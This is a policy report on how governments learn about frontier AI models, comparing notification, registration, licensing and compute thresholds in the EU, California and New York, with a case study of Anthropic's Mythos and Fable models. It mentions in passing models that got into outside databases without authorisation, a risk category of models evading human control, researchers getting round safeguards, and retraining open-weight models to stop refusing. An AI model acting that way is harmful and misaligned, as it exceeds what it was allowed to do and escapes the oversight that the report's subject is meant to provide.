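# How governments learn about powerful AI models: self-reporting, registration and licensing

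## What a government needs to know about a new model, and how it can find out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies build them. A government usually hears of a new one when the developer announces it publicly, or a few weeks earlier if the developer has agreed to let officials test it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments had to rely on whatever information developers chose to volunteer.

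California has required reports from large AI developers since January 2026, the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of the largest models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. US federal policy is still mostly voluntary. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late 2026, describes several bills in Congress that would make testing or incident reporting compulsory, but none has become law yet.

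Governments want to know about these models because some of them may be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the examples of a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one that can carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control. It argued that rules should cover any model that *could* have such abilities, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will. The cyber example has become less hypothetical the fastest. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

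### The government bodies

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs US export controls.
- The White House's "SI Force" (for "super intelligence") follows up a voluntary accord between the administration and the large AI companies.
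- The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.
- The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services, runs registration under the RAISE Act.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers.
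- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, keeps the register of generative AI services offered to the Chinese public.

### The life of a model

Before training a model, a developer's executives approve a budget, and its engineers reserve computing capacity in the company's own data centres or from a cloud provider. They know how large the training run will be, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that add up to the training compute. The cloud provider knows how many chips the developer has booked, but not necessarily what for. Even the developer can only guess what the finished model will be able to do.

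Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, usually by having the model predict the next piece of text over and over. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall, but they can infer little from it about any particular ability. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. The law can apply well before anyone knows what a model can do. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" in New York when it starts a training run on which it intends to use enough computing power to qualify.

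Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for doing a task well. The developer also trains it to decline dangerous requests. Post-training can change what the model can do, and New York counts the computing used for it towards the legal total. By now the company's own testers have a fair idea of the model's abilities, as does any government testing body the company has invited in.

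The developer's staff then use the model to write code or do research, often before any customer sees it. The gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know is widest at this stage, because the company has a working model that the public may not know exists. From 2027, New York will require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every quarter under the current guidance.

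The next two stages, access for selected customers and public release, can happen on the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that the AI company released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. An official who knew only that Anthropic had a new model would have known almost nothing about who could use it and for what.

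When a developer releases a model publicly, the government can learn that it exists, and many outsiders start looking for things the developer missed. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it can no longer see who is using the model and cannot recall it.

Models keep changing after release. Developers update them, customers build products on them, and outsiders can retrain open-weight models. The person who knows most about a retrained version may be someone the developer has never heard of. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with New York's legislators, a developer that reports an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider may describe the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

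### Four kinds of knowledge

At the most basic level, a government may want to know that a model exists, along with its name, developer, date and approximate size. Every further question about the model depends on this information.

A government also needs to know what the model can do, which requires testing. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, so testers want access to the model without its safeguards. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Test results also become outdated, because people find new ways to get more out of a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information emerges.

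A government may also want to know who is using the model and under what safeguards. The developer's customer records are the natural source, but even they can lack the necessary information. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from accessing its two new products, the company found it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Last, a government needs to know who controls the weights. Anyone with a full copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, which is why the theft of weights worries security officials more than misuse of a single account. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* lists unauthorised access to the weights first in its account of the state's definition of a "critical safety incident". Everybody who has downloaded an open-weight model has control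 of it, so ordering the developer to withdraw it would achieve very little.

An official can have any one of these without the others. A testing institute may know a model's abilities in detail but not who the customers are. A company's entry in a register may be accurate and still not show whether someone copied the weights last week.

### Notice, registration and licence

People often use these three words loosely, and the differences matter a good deal.

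A notice is a message from a developer to a government about a model. Sending one is usually called self-reporting, whether or not the law requires it. Registration means that the developer enters the model in an official register and must keep the entry up to date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register each qualifying model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. They compare this with company registration, where a firm must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that the authorities know whom to sue. Their register would not require developers to get approval or meet safety standards.

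A licence is a permission. Under a licensing rule nobody may train or release a model until a government has agreed.

If the office that receives the papers does nothing, a developer that has filed a notice or registration can carry on, but one that needs a licence has to wait. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, uses both registration and licensing. Suppliers must register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and substances of high concern also need special authorisation.

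Licensing requires much more from the government. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says it would need a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for pre-market testing, all of which would take months if not years to set up. It also warns that a licensing scheme could leave a few rich companies in control of the market. The brief, which summarises a longer article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, finds many of the same problems in registration and disclosure.

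A government can also take a halfway position, in which the developer needs no permission but the government can forbid a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would all let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

### The routes by which knowledge arrives

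| Route | Who must act first | Stage at which it works | Power to stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | The developer | Release, or access for selected customers | None |
| Voluntary access | The developer, by agreement with a testing body | Usually between post-training and release; sometimes afterwards too | None |
| Self-reporting | The developer | Whichever stage the law names, or the developer chooses | None from the report itself |
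| Registration | The developer | Before or after release, with later updates | None from the entry itself |
| Licensing | The developer applies, then the government decides | Before training or before release | Yes |
| Official request for information | The government | Any stage, once officials know whom to ask | None from the answer itself |
| Incident report | The developer; in New York also any member of the public | After something has gone wrong | None from the report itself |
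| Employee disclosure | An employee | Any stage, including training and internal use | None |
| Records of computing use | A cloud provider or data-centre operator | Planned run and training | None from the records themselves |

In six of the nine routes, the developer normally acts first. That works fairly well when the developer is known to the authorities, obeys the law and understands its own model. SB 53 relies on this arrangement. Ziosi and colleagues describe its logic as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

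Voluntary access gives a government the deepest look at a model's abilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased systems, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing. Developers can also refuse access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, which was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

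A legal duty to report is harder to abandon, though how much harder depends on the penalty. New York's Attorney General will be able to sue a large developer for failing to file or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The law defines large developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fines alone seem unlikely to deter them.

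The remaining three routes can work even if the developer chooses not to speak, but each has a precondition. An official request works only if officials already suspect there is something to ask about. Employees need protection from retaliation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found this protection in most of the frameworks it examined but not in the RAISE Act. Records of computing use look the most promising in theory, since a large training run needs many chips and somebody has to supply them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on companies that provide computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

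### Knowing about a model without authority over it

The US government and UK AISI both took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both governments therefore knew about the model before its release, but the testing was voluntary and gave neither of them a veto.

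Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

The power to do this came from export-control law and had nothing to do with the testing. As far as the public record shows, the testing did not prompt the order either. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the office that knew the model best did not raise the alarm. UK AISI had also helped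 to test the model, but British users lost access to it under an American order that no British body could lift.

Even the American authority is open to doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model novel, and notes that under three of the department's earlier advisory opinions, remote access to software did not count as an export. A customer of Anthropic has sued to overturn the order.

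A government that learns about a model early can still influence its release. Another developer had previewed its new models to the government, and on 26 June it released them first to a small group of trusted partners because officials had asked it to. Such a request was presumably hard to refuse two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

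## Why governments learn late

Governments usually hear about a new model weeks or months after its developer has it running. This happens for several reasons, and a law requiring developers to report their models would address only some of them.

### The developer has the facts

Outsiders can see very little of a training run. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation authorities, by contrast, may inspect new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Without comparable information about AI, officials cannot assess the risks for themselves, and progress in the field has often surprised them. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now worry regulators most.

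Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, is a more recent example. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026; the public learned of the model on 7 April. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, but the most capable model in the latest one was Claude Opus 4.6, which is far less capable than Mythos Preview.

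### Telling a government has costs

Kolt and colleagues list four worries a developer may have about reporting. Reporting could reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation by disclosing a dangerous ability or an accident, and expose it to legal claims. A company that reports while its competitors stay silent also takes on risks that they avoid. A badly designed reporting requirement could even reduce the information available, because a developer that must hand over its safety test results may decide to test less rigorously.

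It is hard to say how often these worries keep developers quiet, since a silent company has no reason to explain itself. Anthropic, which had been feuding with the Pentagon for months, may be an example. On the day it announced Mythos Preview, a company official said it had been briefing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Commerce Department. The official would not say whether it had told the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

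### Most legal duties begin at release

Product law generally doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself, because the model is not yet a product. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before anyone sells an AI system for high-risk uses such as employment or law enforcement. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) points out that the Act has no equivalent requirement for the most capable general-purpose models. Farrell argues that the Act can still apply as early as the first training run if the developer plans to put the model on the EU market.

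That condition matters a lot for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general sale anywhere. The European Commission took a broader view. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and so had to assess and mitigate risks even from a service it might not offer in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. But a company can do both without giving the Commission a copy of the model.

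Britain relies entirely on the goodwill of developers. California's reporting law was already in force, but its effects are hard to see in what the state published about Mythos. Three weeks after the announcement, the state's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), part of the office that receives the reports, issued a bulletin titled *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). It cites only Anthropic's public documents, two security companies and Reuters, and it dates the preview to 14 April, a week after the actual date. Because the bulletin was for open circulation, it may have left out confidential reports, but an office with good information from the developer would probably have got the date right.

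### Nobody has tested the model yet

A developer cannot report an ability that it has not discovered. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. But it says it learned about the model's hacking ability from testing, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

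Even good tests leave much unknown about what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended one. The model was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process.

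Forecasting does not fill the gap either. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

### The developer is in another country

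Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in April. Only Germany's BSI had opened talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said that without technical details it was difficult to verify the real impact of the flaws Anthropic had found, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed Politico's findings.

The EU can write to Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, the official provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. But Anthropic decides in the United States who can use a model, and since June the US government has shown that it can intervene as well. After the export-control order cut off Anthropic's newest models, the Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter said of Europe's dependence on American technology, "This is something that we have always known, but never really felt" (Fortune, *Anthropic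 shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026).

It would be a mistake to put everything down to distance, though. Britain is a foreign country too, and UK AISI tested the model.

### The agency cannot judge what it hears

Kolt and colleagues want a government body that receives reports to be independent and to have secure systems, technical competence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Few agencies meet all of these conditions. CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had lost more than a third of its staff by April, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Anthropic had briefed the agency on Mythos Preview, but CISA could not use the model, though the National Security Agency (NSA) could. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA was the reason (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

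UK AISI has found ways round the usual limits on government hiring. It can offer technical experts double the normal civil-service salary because the government counts the cost as research and development. The EU AI Office employs its technology specialists on contracts that must be renewed every year and end after six years. It began looking for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and in April 2026 Farrell reported that the post was still empty.

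### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of what hackers could do with it. It gave access to twelve American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

Senior US officials heard about the model's full capabilities before anyone outside the company received it, according to an Anthropic statement in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access until September. Anthropic had offered it access in late May, but the two sides argued for months over its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The US export-control order came during the talks. On 1 July the Commission confirmed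 that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Could use an early version | Anthropic |
| Some weeks before 7 April | BSI | In contact with Anthropic about the new model, but unable to test it | Antena 3 |
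| Before any outside release | Senior US officials | Anthropic briefed them on the model's full capabilities | heise online |
| 7 April | The public | Anthropic announced the model; it said it had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department | Axios |
| 10 April | UK AISI | A British minister confirmed that the institute had tested the model | Antena 3 |
| 13 April | UK AISI | Published its test results | Farrell |
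| Mid-April | European Commission | Would not say whether its talks with Anthropic had covered the model, or whether the AI Office had access | Antena 3 |
| 17 April | European Commission | Confirmed that it was discussing Anthropic's models, including those for cybersecurity | PYMNTS |
| 21 April | CISA | Still had no access, while CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it | Axios |
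| Late May | ENISA | Anthropic offered it access | Business Standard |
| 1 July | European Commission | Confirmed that ENISA still had no access | MLex |
| 10 September | ENISA | Was testing Mythos 5, but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1 | Business Standard |

It is unclear when Anthropic first briefed the US government, when UK AISI started testing the model, or when the Commission first heard of it. The Commission's AI Office was already in regular contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, so the Commission may have known more than its spokespeople would say.

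EU law and ENISA's own slowness do not fully explain its delay, since the same agency under the same law got quicker access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. By September it already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had been in talks with the Commission since at least May, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI may have seen a chance to look more cooperative than its rival, and the June order did not apply to OpenAI's models.

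Access to one version of a model did not guarantee access to a later one. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Anthropic now offers a later version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What a duty to report would have changed

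If every government in the table had been able to require Anthropic to notify it on the day the company's staff began using the model, the Commission and most of Europe's national agencies could have learned of the model up to six weeks earlier. The BSI would have gained less, since it was already talking to the company. How much the US government would have gained depends on the date of that first briefing. If Anthropic had also sent technical findings as they emerged, the Dutch agency might have been able to check the claims instead of reading about them.

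With an earlier trigger, such as the start of training, officials would have known sooner that a large model was coming, but not that it would be good at hacking.

The longest delay in the table came after the announcement. From 7 April to 10 September, just over five months, ENISA knew that Mythos existed but could not test any version of it. A duty to report would not have helped ENISA, or CISA in April, because both agencies needed access to the model. A legal right to test might have given ENISA that access, though the American order could still have prevented it. Hungary has proposed placing independent evaluators in frontier developers' laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. This would address the access problem more directly than any notification, but the EU has few such laboratories of its own.

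### Would it help to know sooner?

One objection to reporting laws is that companies announce their important models anyway, because they want customers and investors to know about them. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for a model it was not putting on general sale, and a company official told Defense One (2026) that bringing the government in early had been a priority from the start. In this case, a law would have added little to what the government knew.

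This is a fair description of Anthropic's conduct towards the US government in this case, but it is weaker as a general argument because we can count only the models that companies announced. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without better visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. There is no public example of that. But a developer that discloses a model by announcing it also chooses the date, the audience and the level of detail, and another company may choose less carefully. According to Farrell, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a similarly capable model with far looser restrictions, within about two weeks of the Mythos announcement.

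Companies can also exaggerate in their announcements. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of overstating what Mythos could do, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Officials who have only the company's claims cannot tell who is right.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that early knowledge is of little use to a government that cannot act on it. ENISA surveyed organisations that run IT systems for others and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within minutes. Six weeks' extra notice of Mythos would have run out before those slower providers had finished patching the flaws they already knew about. ENISA was also still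 working out how to include AI in its official threat rating, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

Early warning is more useful when the response takes years and can start immediately. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. Three days before the companies issued their joint statement, the government called for a faster move to newer encryption standards. Until then, federal agencies had until the end of 2030 to change how even their most important systems set up encrypted connections, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The two companies now plan to finish moving their own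 systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

### Governments measuring for themselves

The idea that governments should collect their own information about AI is older than any of these models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that officials relied too much on calling experts together when a problem came up, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to build permanent systems for measuring AI, like those governments already use for inflation and road traffic.

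They proposed two kinds of work. The first was to test AI products already in use for bias, unreliability and potential for misuse. The US standards agency NIST had shown in 2019 that this was possible, when it tested more than a hundred facial-recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. The second was to track AI research through published papers, benchmark scores, and the data and computing power used in new systems. If officials noticed that AI for cyberattacks was advancing quickly, for example, they could spend more on defence before anyone had a finished weapon.

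Governments could hire outsiders for some of the work, but Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the questions and keep the core data and tools themselves. Doing so would also give governments staff who understood the technology. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a system, the knowledge gap between companies and governments would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and governments would then pass hurried, badly informed laws. They also expected companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests.

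UK AISI now does much of what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. It has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023 with its own tests, and it published results on Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement. But it could do so only because Anthropic let it use the model, which ordinary customers couldn't buy. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to test what any customer could buy, and had explicitly ruled out asking for privileged access.

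Their method could still have given some warning. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. A government that had run such a test on the older model would have had good reason to ask Anthropic about its next one.

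## Choosing which models and developers must report

Developers need to be able to tell whether a reporting law applies to them. The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, which a developer can work out in advance. Legislators could name the companies instead, but they would have to amend the list whenever a new one appeared. If they required a report on every dangerous model, developers would often have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it. US federal officials have not published the criteria for which models their voluntary testing covers.

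### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses to process each token (a word or a piece of one). D is the number of tokens the model reads in training, counting repeats.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. When the model reads a token and predicts the next one (the forward pass), each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training software then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter (the backward pass). This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each layer's parameters, and the other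 finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs to continue to the layer before it. Together they add another 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just under the 10^26 that California and New York use. If the developer then uses 10% more compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26, which exceeds the states' threshold too, although an extra 4.2% would have been enough to cross it.

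The formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, used only 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line. Using the total by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the line.

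The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the formula for large models that use all their parameters for every token, and a second method that requires no knowledge of the model. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion FLOP per second, half of it achieved), 50,000 chips would take about 45 days to train the model in the example. A cloud provider that knew how many chips a customer was running, and for how long, could make roughly the same calculation.

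The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could be from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. This makes no difference in Europe, where the whole range is above the threshold. New York's definition of a frontier model contains no margin of error, so a developer this close to 10^26 would be wise to assume that its model will exceed that figure.

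### What each law counts

| Line | Where | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | Whether a model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | Whether the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings a duty to notify the Commission |
| A third of the original model's training compute | EU | Whether a company that modifies another's model becomes its provider |
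| 10^26 operations | California, New York | Whether a developer is a "frontier developer" |
| $500 million in annual revenue | California, New York | Whether a frontier developer is a "large" one, with more duties |

In Europe, developers must generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If it builds a model out of existing ones, it must also count the computation used to train them. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the "reward models" that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

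The rule about discarded samples could greatly increase the total. In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes many attempts at a task and learns from some of them. These attempts seem to fall under the rule, although the Commission wrote it for artificial data in general. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If the model makes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on 10 of them, generating the attempts takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

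The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. California's SB 53 uses the same definition. Neither law mentions synthetic data, so a developer that uses a lot of compute to generate its own training text has a clearer duty to count that compute in Europe than in the United States.

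Because later training counts toward a model's total computation, a model can cross a reporting threshold long after its release. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life. It expects developers to estimate the total computation before that run and, if the estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations, to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use.

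These definitions cover only general models. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include systems that only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, even if training them took ten times the threshold of 10^23 operations. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fall outside the rules too, though it might be more useful than a chatbot to someone making a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

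The EU also allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, which can't rely on safeguards it has added, and carry out its duties in the meantime. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

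### When another company modifies the model

Most companies that work with AI adapt models that somebody else trained. If they all had to report, the authorities would receive thousands of notices about customer-service bots. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

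For the model in the example, a third of the original training compute is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which very few companies could afford. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth as much, so a company planning a large modification has a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

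The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more computing power on a larger model. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for such models, including notification. Its technical documentation only has to cover what it changed. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third now and says the rule is mainly for the future.

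The rule relies on computation, which is a poor guide to a modification's danger. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission treats the one-third figure as indicative, and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could therefore in principle treat the developer of a dangerous version as a provider even if the modification took little computation. But that developer would have little reason to think the law applied, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances.

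New York's definition of a frontier developer is more lenient still. It covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it would be covered only if its own computation reached that threshold, because the original developer's would not count.

### How many models are above the lines

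Nobody outside the companies can count exactly how many models exceed a given level of training compute, because developers often don't publish the figures. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from parameter and token counts where it can get them, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For other models, it has to guess from benchmark scores. It has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

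This agrees with *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which puts the number of public models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The American threshold therefore probably covers a few dozen models by now, and the EU threshold many more, but this estimate depends on a projection, not a count.

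Kumar and Manning also made a forecast of their own:

- Above 10^25 FLOP, they expected 165 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number would be between 103 and 306.
- Above 10^26 FLOP, they expected 81, with a 90% chance of between 45 and 148.

The estimates start from the total computation available for AI, which is expected to grow about fourfold each year. They assume that developers will use 40% of it to train the models they release, falling to 30% from 2027, and will divide that share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. The estimates are probably a little low because the underlying database includes only notable models. However, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States, and the EU may not treat all the image and video generators as general-purpose.

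Whether 165 models is too many depends on what the law requires developers to do. Going from 30 models to 165 in under four years means about three new ones a month, and even a small office can read three notices a month. If officials also had to examine each model's safety tests, they would soon fall behind and spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

In the EU, developers must test models that cross the threshold and reduce their risks, and the growing number of such models has led to calls for change. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change it without new legislation, and by February 2026 had made reviewing it a priority for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission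 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

### The argument over compute thresholds

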